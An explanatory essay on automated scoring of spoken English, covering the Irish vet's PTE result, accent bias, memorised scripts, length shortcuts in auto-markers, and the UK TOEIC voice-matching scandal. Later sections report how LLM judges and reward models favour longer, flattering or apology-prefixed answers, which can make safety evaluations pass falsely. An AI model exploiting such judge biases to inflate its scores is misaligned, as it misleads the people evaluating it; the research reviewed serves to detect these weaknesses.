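In August 2017, Irish and Australian news outlets reported that an Irish vet had failed a computer-scored test of spoken English. Louise Kennedy, a native speaker with two degrees, had worked in Australia for two years on a skilled worker visa and wanted permanent residency. She took PTE Academic, which uses Versant's technology to score speech. She scored 74 for speaking, on a scale from 10 to 90, and needed 79.

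The software may have been unable to understand an Irish accent, as many readers will have concluded, but there are other possibilities. The marking guide may define fluency too narrowly, Kennedy may have had an unlucky day, or the score may have been sound but misused in the visa rules. Each explanation puts the fault in a different inference, and fixing one wouldn't fix the others.

### What Kennedy needed the score for

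The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa* reported that the government required a score of 79. Sasha Hampson, Pearson's head of English for Asia Pacific, disputed this in The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers*. She said that the government required only 65, that Kennedy must have needed additional visa points for unrelated reasons, and that her score of 74 was well within the range for a native speaker. The immigration department said that Irish citizens didn't need to take an English test for this visa, according to *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application* from SBS, an Australian public broadcaster. Kennedy told SBS that without the test she had only 45 of the 60 visa points she needed.

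These statements are mostly compatible. Applicants earned points for things like age, work experience and English. An Irish passport counted as proof of basic competence in English, which earned no points. To earn points for English, an applicant had to score 65 in each of the four skills ("Proficient") or 79 in each ("Superior"), according to the old cut scores in Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic*. Kennedy's result seems to have earned her 10 points, for a total of 55. SBS reported that a "Superior" result would have been enough.

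Pearson was right that 79 wasn't the minimum score for the visa, although 65 wasn't the minimum for an Irish citizen either. The department was right that Kennedy could meet the English requirement without a test, but she would then have been 15 points short of the total she needed. Kennedy was right that she couldn't reach that total without a good test score.

Pearson offered her a free resit in five weeks, and the department said she could ask for a review or try another company's test. She was pregnant and worried that her current visa would run out, so she applied for a visa as the wife of an Australian, which cost $3,330 more.

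In SBS's *PTE company*, Hampson replied that native speakers shouldn't assume they will get a perfect score, because "Nobody has perfect mastery of the English language". This is a fair explanation of how a native speaker could score below 90 without a software fault, but it doesn't explain why Kennedy got 74 rather than the 79 she needed.

### Did the program mishear her accent?

An accent could lower a score in two ways. The speech recogniser might transcribe the wrong words, which would make the answer look less relevant or accurate. Or the program might score an Irish vowel as mispronounced because it was trained mostly on other accents. In both cases, the scoring inference would fail if careful human raters would have given the answer a higher mark.

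Pearson trained its scoring program on human ratings. Its *Score Guide* (2024) describes a field test in which more than 10,000 people gave 450,000 spoken answers, and raters gave over a million ratings. The program's overall speaking scores correlated 0.89 with the human scores, or 0.96 after an adjustment for strict and lenient raters. Pearson (2018) reports lower correlations for separate qualities, 0.81 for pronunciation and 0.82 for fluency, from 158 people.

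A correlation across all test takers can't rule out unfairness to a small group. Suppose that 1% of test takers are Irish, scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the program takes 5 points off every Irish test taker's score. The correlation of 0.96 would fall by about 0.0005, too little to notice.

Pearson (2019) says its speech processor has learned from more than 126 accents and "can deal with all of these accents equally", but gives no results by accent. The figure may not be a count of accents. The same white paper gives 126 as the number of countries the field test's participants came from, and the later score guide gives it as the number of their native languages. A count of native languages would group English speakers from Dublin, Glasgow and Houston together, though their accents differ.

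Research on other speech recognisers gives some reason for concern. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on recordings of many English accents. They measured word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. In a collection of accents from the British Isles, Irish English had the highest average error rate, about 9 percentage points above southern British English. The gap shrank over the whole period but widened again with the latest releases, and for the newest system, from November 2025, it was back at its average.

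Metzger and colleagues think developers don't notice such gaps because they seldom test for them. Only 12 of the 61 English speech evaluations in the developers' technical reports considered accent diversity at all.

Pronunciation scores depend on individual sounds as well as words, and there is similar evidence for programs that transcribe sounds. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that accent and ethnicity had more robust effects on error rates than gender did. In one dataset, speakers in the "Latino" and "Asian" groups had higher error rates than speakers from nearly every region of the United States. Accurate transcription of slight accent differences doesn't fully explain these gaps, because they remained when the researchers stopped penalising confusions between similar sounds.

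Neither study tested Pearson's program, and the systems they tested are newer than the one that scored Kennedy. PTE's recogniser, like Versant's, can also predict the words candidates will say when they read a text aloud, though less well when they describe a picture. The studies make the accent explanation plausible but can't show that it is true in Kennedy's case.

### What one case can prove

If Pearson had claimed that every fluent speaker gets at least 79, Kennedy's result would have disproved it, but Hampson had said nearly the opposite. One result also can't show that Irish speakers tend to get lower marks than they deserve, because that is a claim about a group.

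Another complaint appeared in the same week. A former radio newsreader from Singapore, now an Australian citizen training as a nurse, got 90 for listening and writing but 62 for speaking, eight points less than she needed to register. Her results add little evidence about accents, although they look even stranger than Kennedy's. Test takers who are pleased with their scores rarely contact newspapers, so two complaints could be published whether or not the test treats accents fairly.

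To test for accent bias, Pearson could take a random sample of recordings from each of several accent groups and have trained raters score them without seeing the machine's scores. Some of the raters should know the accent well, since raters can be biased too. Pearson could then compare the average difference between machine and human scores across the groups. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 7 points among speakers in each group. With 100 Irish and 100 English speakers, the standard error of the comparison would be about 1 point, so a bias of 3 points would probably be detectable.

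The published evidence on PTE's fairness is much less direct. Pearson's *How do we keep language testing fair for everyone?* mentions checks for differential item functioning, which examine whether people of equal ability from different groups do equally well on a question, but it reports no results. Zhu and Aryadoust (2022), in *An investigation of mother tongue differential item functioning*, looked for such differences between PTE candidates with different first languages, but only in the reading section.

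Even a published check of this kind on the speaking section might miss the problem. Testers usually estimate a candidate's ability from the candidate's other answers, so if the program took the same amount off every answer an Irish candidate gave, no question would stand out as unfair.

### Or did it apply a narrow definition of fluency?

The program may have transcribed every word correctly and still given Kennedy a low mark for fluency. In one PTE task, candidates look at a chart or picture for 25 seconds and then describe it for 40 seconds. The top fluency mark of 5 requires speech with no hesitations, repetitions or false starts, and a 4 allows at most one hesitation. Many native speakers would pause twice while working out what a chart shows and drop to a 3.

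If this is what happened, the scoring inference holds, because a careful rater with the same marking guide would agree with the machine. The explanation inference is the weak one, because a score that depends on not hesitating reflects how quickly someone reads charts and how well they have rehearsed, as well as how well they speak English. Having a person rescore the recording or training the recogniser on more Irish voices wouldn't help.

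Pearson's current advice lends this some support. In Pearson's *Why fluent English speakers don't always get a perfect score*, Alistair Van Moere, now a technical adviser to the company, explains that recent learners sometimes outscore people who have spoken English for a long time, and that the fluent speakers often haven't prepared for the test. Pearson presents this as a reason to practise, and every exam has the problem to some degree. But familiarity with a task isn't skill in spoken English, so Messick would have called its effect on scores construct-irrelevant variance. Pearson could measure the effect by having native speakers take the test before and after a few hours of practice.

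### How often bad luck would decide the result

Pearson publishes the average standard error of its scores for five levels of ability, based on tests taken in 2019. For speaking, the error is 5.6 points at the level that includes Kennedy's 74 and 6.9 points at the next level up, which includes the cut score of 79. Her score was 5 points below the cut score, which is less than one standard error at either level.

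The table shows how often someone would score below 79 by chance. A person's true score is their average over many sittings. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.9 points and independent between sittings, and it ignores rounding.

| True speaking score | Chance of scoring below 79 in one sitting | Chance of scoring below 79 in both of two sittings |
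|---|---|---|
| 74 | 77% | 59% |
| 79 | 50% | 25% |
| 82 | 33% | 11% |
| 85 | 19% | 4% |

A person whose true score is exactly 79, the cut score, falls short half the time. The cut score is 3 points, or 0.43 standard errors, below a true score of 82, and a normal curve has 33% of its area below that point. So one in three people with a true score of 82 would fail on their first attempt, even though they are good enough to pass.

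The rule for "Superior" English was harsher than this because applicants needed 79 in all four skills. Pearson's measurement errors at this level are 5.3 points for listening, 5.8 for reading and 5.5 for writing. If the errors in the four skills were independent, an applicant with a true score of 82 in each skill would reach 79 in all four only about 24% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since some tasks count towards two skills and luck on one of them affects both scores. Pearson's overall score is more precise, with an error of 3.8 points, but the rule didn't use it.

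Resits help both people who deserve to pass and people who don't. Someone with a true score of 74 has a 23% chance of reaching 79 on the first attempt and a 41% chance of reaching it at least once in two attempts. Similarly, if an AI developer can rerun a safety test until its model passes, a model that should fail is more likely to pass.

Bad luck could therefore explain Kennedy's 74 without any fault in the software. If she was unlucky, her scores would probably have risen on a resit, whereas a misheard accent would have lowered them every time. She didn't take the resit, so nobody can check whether they would have risen.

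### Was 79 the right number?

An accurate score can still be a poor basis for a decision. Pearson's white paper describes PTE Academic as a test for non-native speakers who want to study in English, but Australia used it to award points to skilled workers. To justify the extra points for 79, the government would need evidence that people who score 79 do better in Australia than people who score 74. In Kennedy's case, the government had more direct evidence than a speaking test, because she had already worked there as a vet for two years.

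However, 79 may not have been too strict. Pearson (2025) compared the scores of 1,522 people who took both PTE Academic and IELTS, whose scale goes up to 9. A PTE score of 79 matched 8.5 on IELTS in listening and reading and 7.5 in writing, but only 7.0 in speaking. Participants took a revised version of PTE, so the figures may not apply to 2017. If they are roughly right, the uniform cut score was easier to reach in speaking than in any other skill.

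Australia has since given each skill its own cut score. For tests taken from 7 August 2025, the Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English* page lists 69 for listening, 70 for reading, 85 for writing and 88 for speaking. "Proficient" English now requires 76 in speaking, so a candidate who scored 74 in speaking on the new test would get no points for English. The department warns that the old and new tests are different, so the new cut scores don't show how Kennedy would have done. But the "Superior" cut score for speaking has moved close to the top of the scale, where measurement was least precise in 2019, with an average error of 9.6 points.

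Matching cut scores to IELTS is also limited because a conversion table can be right on average and still predict one person's score poorly. Saville, O'Sullivan and Clark (2021) report in *Investigating the relationship between IELTS Academic and PTE-Academic* that people's speaking scores on the two tests were only weakly related. Their report comes from the organisations that own IELTS, but an earlier study by Pearson, a competitor, found the same. Kennedy might have done much better, or worse, with a human examiner.

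### Candidates who memorised their answers

Pearson also had to deal with people whose scores were too high. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), by two Pearson researchers, describes real candidates who learn a script and recite it whatever the question is, as the invented university applicant did earlier.

In one script for the picture task, the candidate says they have a beautiful picture in front of them, names three colours and three numbers, and ends by calling the picture very informative. Some people choose the colours and numbers before the exam. Hughes and Clesham say this script doesn't earn a high mark. Other scripts are more sophisticated and seem relevant to almost any topic, so both the program and expert raters have trouble spotting them.

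The fluency rules favour memorised speech, because someone reciting doesn't need to pause and think. The marking guide could therefore penalise a native speaker who pauses to work out what to say and reward a weaker speaker who has memorised an answer.

The visa rules made such scripts more attractive. Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, studied people who took the test more than once. Hughes and Clesham quote their argument that Australia's strict requirements encourage candidates to use any strategy they think will work, whether or not it improves their English. Some candidates put on a British accent or spoke like a robot because someone had told them the software would score it higher.

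From its launch in 2009, the test gave no marks for answers that were completely off topic. In 2022 Pearson added a program that compared each extended answer with a collection of known scripts, assessed its coherence and how much of it was original, and gave it a "gaming score" from 0 to 1. Answers with a gaming score above a certain threshold got no marks.

Pearson checked the program against two human raters on 1,000 spoken answers. The raters agreed on 823, and among these the program never flagged an answer that both raters had cleared. This result is reassuring about obvious cases, but it excludes the 177 answers on which the raters disagreed, where false flags are probably most likely. Hughes and Clesham also don't report how many scripted answers the program missed.

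The check on written answers had a different weakness. The program flagged 16 essays that both raters had accepted, and Pearson reviewed them and decided that the program was right every time. It may have been right, since raters can't know every script in circulation. But if Pearson can overrule its raters whenever they disagree with the program, their ratings are not an independent test of it.

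### Human review and new tasks

In 2024 Pearson added human raters to the routine scoring of speech. They mark the content of picture descriptions and lecture summaries alongside the program, and a senior rater settles any disagreement. The raters also see a label showing whether the program found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming.

Pearson tested the change on 998 people, and their speaking scores with and without the human marks correlated at 0.95. The raters in this trial couldn't see the program's labels, so the trial doesn't show how much the labels influence raters. A rater who sees "significant evidence of gaming" before listening may be less willing to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt.

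Pearson (2025) announced two new speaking tasks from 7 August 2025, in which candidates respond to a described situation and summarise a group discussion. The tasks make up about 32% of the speaking score, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. They make the test cover more of what people do with spoken English, which reduces construct underrepresentation. New tasks also make old scripts less useful for a while, although Hughes and Clesham expect determined candidates to learn to game new tasks too.

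None of this addresses Kennedy's complaint. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that people now check content in seven of the 22 question types but never mark pronunciation or fluency. Pearson presents this as a protection because a human marker can't then hold a candidate's accent against them, but it protects candidates only if the scoring program treats accents fairly.

The exception is a candidate who asks for a rescore. Two human raters then mark every extended answer again, with a third if they disagree, and the new result replaces the old one even if it is lower. Pearson must therefore have a growing set of recordings that both its program and people have scored in full. Candidates who ask for a rescore aren't a random sample, but comparing their old and new scores by accent would be an easy way to start looking for bias.

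## Automatic markers that reward longer answers

People who speak English well usually say more in a minute than people who speak it badly, so a computer can predict a human rater's score fairly well from the length of an answer. The prediction fails once candidates learn that longer answers score higher and start padding, much as some PTE candidates learned to recite scripts. Machine-learning researchers call it a shortcut when a marker relies too heavily on an easy feature like length.

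In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) looked for shortcuts in two automatic markers and tried to reduce them. They work at Cambridge University and received support for the research from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sells English exams.

### The recordings and the two markers

The recordings come from Speak & Improve, a website where learners practise English. They answer short personal questions, give an opinion, describe a diagram and respond to questions on a topic. Humans scored each part from 1 to 6, roughly from beginner to advanced, and every answer has the score of the part it belongs to. Gao and colleagues trained their markers on 39,490 answers and evaluated them on another 3,209.

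The text marker uses ModernBERT, a language model that the researchers trained further to predict the human scores from a speech recogniser's transcript. The audio marker uses wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that works directly from the sound. SpeechRater's designers chose the measurements it uses, but these two markers receive no count of words or seconds. Their scores can still depend on an answer's length because they process the whole answer.

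### How to test for a shortcut

Human scores also rise with length, so a correlation between machine scores and length doesn't prove that the marker relies on a shortcut. Gao and colleagues therefore check whether machine scores correlate with a proxy feature much more strongly than human scores do. Their proxy features are word count for the text marker and seconds of speech for the audio marker. They chose word count over the number of different words because learners can easily follow the advice to "speak for longer".

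They measure this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings of the same people. Here is an invented example.

| Learner | Words spoken | Human score | Machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Ben | 60 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Cara | 80 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Dev | 100 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Eva | 120 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

If no two people tie, the correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

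where *n* is the number of people and *d* is the difference between a person's two ranks. From lowest to highest, the learners rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by words and 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 by human score. The squared differences add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The machine ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, which gives a correlation of 0.9 with word count and 0.8 with the human scores.

The raters thought Cara was the best speaker, but the machine gave first place to Eva, who talked the longest. A company that published only the 0.8 would still seem to have a good marker.

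The real results look similar. The last row is for Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model that scored the transcripts without training on human scores.

| Scores from | Correlation with human scores | With word count | With speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Text marker | 0.758 | 0.872 | – |
| Audio marker | 0.612 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.755 | 0.733 | – |

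By this test, both trained markers use a shortcut. The text marker's ranking is closer to a ranking by word count than to the raters' ranking. The audio marker agrees with the raters less well (0.612) than word count alone does (0.659).

Qwen agreed with the raters almost as well as the text marker did, and its scores depended less on length. Gao and colleagues think this is because Qwen was never trained on the raters' scores and so could not learn shortcuts specific to the task. They add that it still shows some bias towards long answers.

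### Does a higher correlation mean that training went wrong?

Automatic markers are usually trained to minimise squared error against human scores. A marker does this best by giving each answer the average human score of all answers that share the features it can detect. Human scores also depend on things the marker can't detect, including the raters' own inconsistency, and the effects of these average out. The features it can detect, such as length, therefore explain a larger share of the variation in its scores than in the raters' scores.

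If a marker did this perfectly, its Pearson correlation with any feature it can detect would equal the correlation between human scores and that feature, divided by the marker's correlation with human scores. For the text marker and word count, this gives 0.659 / 0.758 = 0.87, almost exactly what Gao and colleagues found. For the audio marker and speaking time, it gives 0.74, slightly above the actual 0.705. The rule is only approximate for Spearman correlations, but it suggests that the markers may rely on length about as much as an ideal predictor with the same accuracy would.

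Automatic markers are still vulnerable to padding. Length is a useful clue to ability when people aren't trying to exploit it, but a marker can't learn from its training data how to score answers that have been padded on purpose.

### Penalising length during training

When a marker takes word count as an input, its designers can remove it or give it less weight. Gao and colleagues needed another method because their markers have no such input. They changed what training tries to minimise to

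−*ρ*(machine, human) + *λ* × *ρ*(machine, length),

where *ρ* is the Spearman correlation. The first term gets smaller as the marker's ranking gets closer to the raters'. The second gets larger as its ranking gets closer to a ranking by length. The number *λ* sets how much agreement with the raters the marker should give up to depend less on length. Ranks change in jumps, which training can't handle, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

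Suppose one marker correlates 0.8 with the raters and 0.9 with length, and another correlates 0.7 with the raters and 0.5 with length. When *λ* is 0.1, the totals are −0.71 and −0.65, so training favours the first marker. When *λ* is 0.3, the totals are −0.53 and −0.55, so training favours the second.

Gao and colleagues tried values of *λ* from 0 to 0.30 and describe two ways to use the penalty. In "human alignment", an exam provider raises *λ* until the marker's scores correlate with length as much as the raters' scores do. This took a *λ* of about 0.13 for the text marker, with little loss of accuracy, and about 0.17 for the audio marker, with a moderate loss. In "malpractice suppression", the provider raises *λ* further and accepts a larger loss. The researchers show the losses as curves, not figures, but they mention that at high values agreement with the raters could fall so low that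 a standard way of converting the marker's output to the 1-to-6 scale would have reversed the ranking.

They also checked that the penalty was selective. The text marker's correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence, which partly reflects how clearly someone speaks, matched the human level from the start and hardly changed until the penalty was strong.

Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because someone who can talk about a diagram for a minute often knows more English than someone who stops after ten seconds. A marker could also match the raters' correlation by rewarding repetition, even if the raters reward long answers for developing an idea. Gao and colleagues report correlations on practice answers, but no scores for padded ones. A more direct test would be to add repeated sentences to some recordings and see whether the scores rise.

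### The essay that repeated itself 37 times

In *Stumping E-Rater*, an ETS study, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) examined how ETS's essay-scoring program, e-rater, could go wrong if it were the only marker in a high-stakes exam. They told professors, students and testing specialists how the program worked and invited them to trick it. As Gao and colleagues recount, the most effective essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from the human reader.

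Twenty-seven people wrote 63 essays. Powers and colleagues found that when writers expected e-rater to score an essay too high, they were right 26 times out of 30. Two human readers' scores correlated 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS later made the program flag this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters.

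A later version of e-rater did well on ordinary essays. *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) compared it with human raters on two kinds of essay from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. On essays about a general issue, e-rater's scores correlated 0.79 with the first human rater's, while a second human rater's correlated 0.74 with the first's. The two studies aren't directly comparable because ETS had improved e-rater in between, but they show how much a marker's apparent accuracy can depend on whether writers are trying to exploit it.

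A marker that relies on length will be right most of the time because good answers in ordinary data also tend to be long, and the overall correlation won't reveal this shortcut. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, scored 130 learners' speech using only measures of timing and clarity, not meaning. The scores correlated 0.764 with the average fluency ratings of about 80 people. Timing is part of fluency, so this isn't a fault, but it shows that a marker can achieve a high correlation without understanding what the speaker says.

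The overall correlation between machine and human scores may barely change even after some candidates learn to pad their answers, just as it would barely change if the machine were biased against Irish candidates. Suppose the correlation is 0.76, and 2% of candidates, no better or worse than the rest, raise their machine scores by one standard deviation through padding. The correlation then falls only to about 0.75.

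Gao and colleagues' test is better than a single accuracy figure, but it finds only shortcuts that somebody thought to measure. They argue that a program can count any trick simple enough to pass on as advice, such as using more adjectives, which seems too optimistic. "Sound confident" and "start by praising the question" are easy advice to follow, but they are harder for a program to measure than word count. The test can also miss a trick that is rare in the data. Hardly any ordinary essays repeat a paragraph 37 times, so correlations from them are little help in predicting how an automatic marker would score one that does. ETS learned how the program scored such an essay by asking people to try to fool it.

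### AI models that judge other models' answers

AI developers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better. They can check in the same way whether the model uses length as a shortcut, by measuring whether it chooses the longer answer more often than people do.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve automatic judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the judges favoured longer answers more than people did. On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap disappeared when the two answers were similar in length and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer answers also differ in content, so length may not account for the whole gap. Only one person labelled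 each pair, and careless labels would pull the human figure towards 50%, which could also explain part of the gap.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tried making the summaries equal in length. Four LLM judges compared summaries of 200 science articles and chose the longer one 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, this fell to 57%. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so some of the original preference may have been reasonable. With length controlled, the order of the summaries, which is also irrelevant to quality, mattered more. When judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout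 of the prompt.

Other researchers found little or no preference for length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on one benchmark, including models released in early 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from a single set of instructions, and don't report how strongly people preferred longer answers in the same pairs. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found that a GPT-5 judge gave wordier customer-service replies no advantage. By contrast, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that some judges that handle images as well as text strongly preferred the wordier answer even when both answers meant the same thing.

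These differences suggest that developers should test each judge on the task it will be used for, and test for biases other than a preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), for example, found that the largest bias in five judges concerned style, mostly a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then rewrote each new version back, so that both answers in a pair had been through the same process. Across the five features, the choices of a reward model (a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, used to train other models) correlated +0.36 on average with the exaggerated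 feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time.

An apology may be the most worrying feature of an answer for safety evaluations. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, on pairs made up of an answer and a copy that began with an apology and a statement that it couldn't respond. The two were otherwise identical, including any harmful content, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time. In a more realistic test with answers from two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Padding the answers without changing their meaning shifted the win rate by less than 2.5 points.

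The judges that agreed best with people weren't necessarily the hardest to fool. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant illustrate why with a hypothetical test set in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge can agree closely with the human labels on that set by recognising apologies.

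## Voice recognition and the cancelled UK student visas

In 2014 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, began cancelling student visas because software had matched the voice on one English speaking test with the voice on another. Unlike Versant and SpeechRater, which score how well people speak, this software only compared voices, so its mistakes aren't evidence about whether a computer can mark spoken English. The government's failure was to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud before anyone had measured how often this automated evidence was wrong.

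The test was the TOEIC (Test of English for International Communication), another ETS exam, which the Home Office accepted as proof of English from 2011 to 2014.

### What the BBC filmed and how ETS responded

On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage from two test centres. Registered candidates stood aside while proxies with better English took the speaking test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. According to the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), a ruling on two later immigration appeals, customers paid £500 for a "guaranteed pass", about three times the official fee. The proxies got £50 per exam, and the staff who were supposed to supervise the exams organised the fraud.

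The Home Office asked ETS to check the TOEIC tests taken since 2011. *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes the method. A professional proxy takes many tests under different names, so ETS used software to find voices that appeared under more than one name. The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests worldwide, or 88%. Two trained listeners then independently checked each match. They confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the rest because they had some doubt. Finally, ETS looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it.

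The National Audit Office reports that ETS ruled 58% of the 58,459 tests taken in the UK "invalid", meaning that it was certain a proxy had spoken. It ruled another 39% "questionable", sometimes only because the test centre had many invalid results, and cleared 2,222.

The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, where it could identify them, and didn't let them retake the test. People with questionable results had to take a new test and attend an interview to extend their stay. According to the High Court judgment in *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), the government cancelled or refused permission to stay in over 40,000 cases. By March 2019, at least 11,356 people with invalid or questionable results had left the country, though not all because of the test. The Home Office had removed 2,468 of them by force.

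The APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs, heard from three of the accused students. One of them, Sheikh Shariful Amin, had started a business with two employees when he lost his visa, and he now owed £30,000. The group also heard that the first lists the Home Office sent to colleges didn't separate invalid results from questionable ones. Most colleges, afraid of losing their licences, expelled everyone on the list, and students could not keep their visas without a college. The group heard mostly one side, because ETS declined to give evidence, the Home Office didn't attend, and a charity that campaigns for the students ran the group's secretariat.

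### How strong was the evidence of cheating?

There is no serious doubt that many people cheated. By April 2019, British courts had convicted 25 organisers. One criminal group in Manchester controlled three colleges and charged around £750 for a test that normally cost £180. ETS classed 1,052 of the colleges' 2,039 tests as invalid and the other 987 as questionable. Investigators proved the group's fraud with evidence from computers, documents and unannounced visits, so the case doesn't rest on voice matching alone.

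The National Audit Office found that 92% of invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, compared with 28% of the tests that ETS cleared. One would expect this difference if professionals had taken the invalid tests.

About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored below the level required for study, which is hard to explain because few customers would pay a proxy who spoke poor English. The Home Office replied that some visas, such as those for marriage, require only a low score. ETS also cleared just 93 people at the highest level of fluency, although a comparable Pearson test had a noticeable cluster of candidates at that level. Some honest TOEIC candidates must have spoken excellent English too, and if ETS cleared hardly any of them, others may be among the accused.

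The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had taken place on a large scale, but that nobody could say accurately how many innocent people ETS had identified as cheats. It found no sign that the Home Office had tried to find out who those innocent people were.

### Why two experts disagreed about the error rate

ETS had never used voice recognition on the TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot and had no control group. Testing the process on a few hundred recordings of people known to have taken their own tests would have shown how often it wrongly flagged someone. In June 2014 five civil servants visited ETS to learn how the voice recognition worked, but none had expertise in the technology.

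Peter French, a forensic speech scientist, told the APPG on TOEIC that the Home Office invited him and other outside experts to a confidential meeting in August 2014, where they listed technical questions for ETS to answer. He never received the answers, and heard nothing more until February 2016, when the government asked him for a report. By then Philip Harrison, a consultant at French's firm, had written one for the National Union of Students.

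Harrison had no measurements of ETS's process, so he relied on typical figures. He thought the software might misclassify between 1% and 20% of recordings and human listeners up to 30%, and suggested that as many as 2,000 people might be victims of an error. Multiplying the two worst cases gives about the same number, since 20% of 30% is 6%, and 6% of ETS's 33,663 invalid UK results is 2,020. This assumes that the listeners' mistakes are independent of the software's. If two people sound alike, the software and the listeners may both confuse them, and the combined error rate would be higher.

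French estimated that well under 1% of the people ETS had accused were innocent. He started from the 2% error rate in a pilot of voice recognition on the TOEFL, which he assumed also applied to the TOEIC. He reasoned that the listeners would have reduced it further, because they used strict criteria, could consider more features of speech than the software did, and had rejected 42% of its matches.

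But the 42% can be read another way. If the software had an error rate of 2%, it made at most about 1,300 mistakes on 66,471 tests, yet the listeners rejected 24,729 matches. The number of rejections can't show why. The listeners may have rejected more than 23,000 correct matches as a precaution, which would make ETS's list very cautious. Or the software may have done much worse on TOEIC recordings than in the pilot, which would make French's starting point wrong.

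The experts therefore disagreed mainly about which borrowed figures to use. French had more information than Harrison, including details of the listeners' training, but neither knew what software ETS had used or how accurate its listeners were, and neither could listen to many recordings. Half of the few recordings Harrison heard were too poor for voice analysis by his standards.

ETS's head of testing defended its listeners in a 2018 witness statement, saying that 19 staff had experience of voice checks on the TOEFL and that the roughly 70 others who joined them were trained and paired with experienced colleagues. ETS tested the newcomers and dropped a few who didn't meet its standard. These precautions make gross carelessness less likely, but they don't establish the listeners' error rate.

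### What a small error rate means for honest people

Suppose 30,000 honest people take a speaking test. If the software and listeners together wrongly match 1% of them, 300 people are falsely accused of cheating. If the rate is 10%, 3,000 are.

The chance that an accused person is innocent also depends on the base rate, here the share of candidates who used a proxy. The table shows three invented test centres with 1,000 candidates each, where the process catches every proxy.

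| Candidates who used a proxy | Honest people accused at a 1% rate | Share of the accused who are honest | Honest people accused at a 10% rate | Share of the accused who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% | 50 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% | 98 | 83% |

An accusation is almost certainly right at a thoroughly corrupt centre, even if the voice matching is mediocre, whereas at a mostly honest centre even a 1% false-match rate makes a third of the accusations false. The Home Office was therefore right to treat evidence about individual centres as important, and it prepared reports on about 20 of them for use in court. However, it cancelled visas over invalid results from any centre.

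The error rate can't be worked out from ETS's totals. ETS classified 33,663 of 58,361 UK results as invalid. If we assume again that it caught every proxy, those totals are consistent with a 1% error rate, which would mean about 250 innocent people among the accused, or a 10% rate, which would mean about 2,700.

The test centre data give French some support. Of 96 UK centres, 33 had no invalid results. At a 10% false-match rate, a centre with 100 honest candidates would almost certainly have had at least one. However, the National Audit Office doesn't report how many people took the test at these centres. ETS had also reclassified some results to match the local pattern, which could have removed isolated false matches from clean centres.

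### A perfect match on the wrong recording

Even flawless voice recognition software can show only that the same person speaks on two recordings. To conclude that a named candidate cheated, one also has to know that the recording came from that candidate's test and that the candidate agreed to use a proxy.

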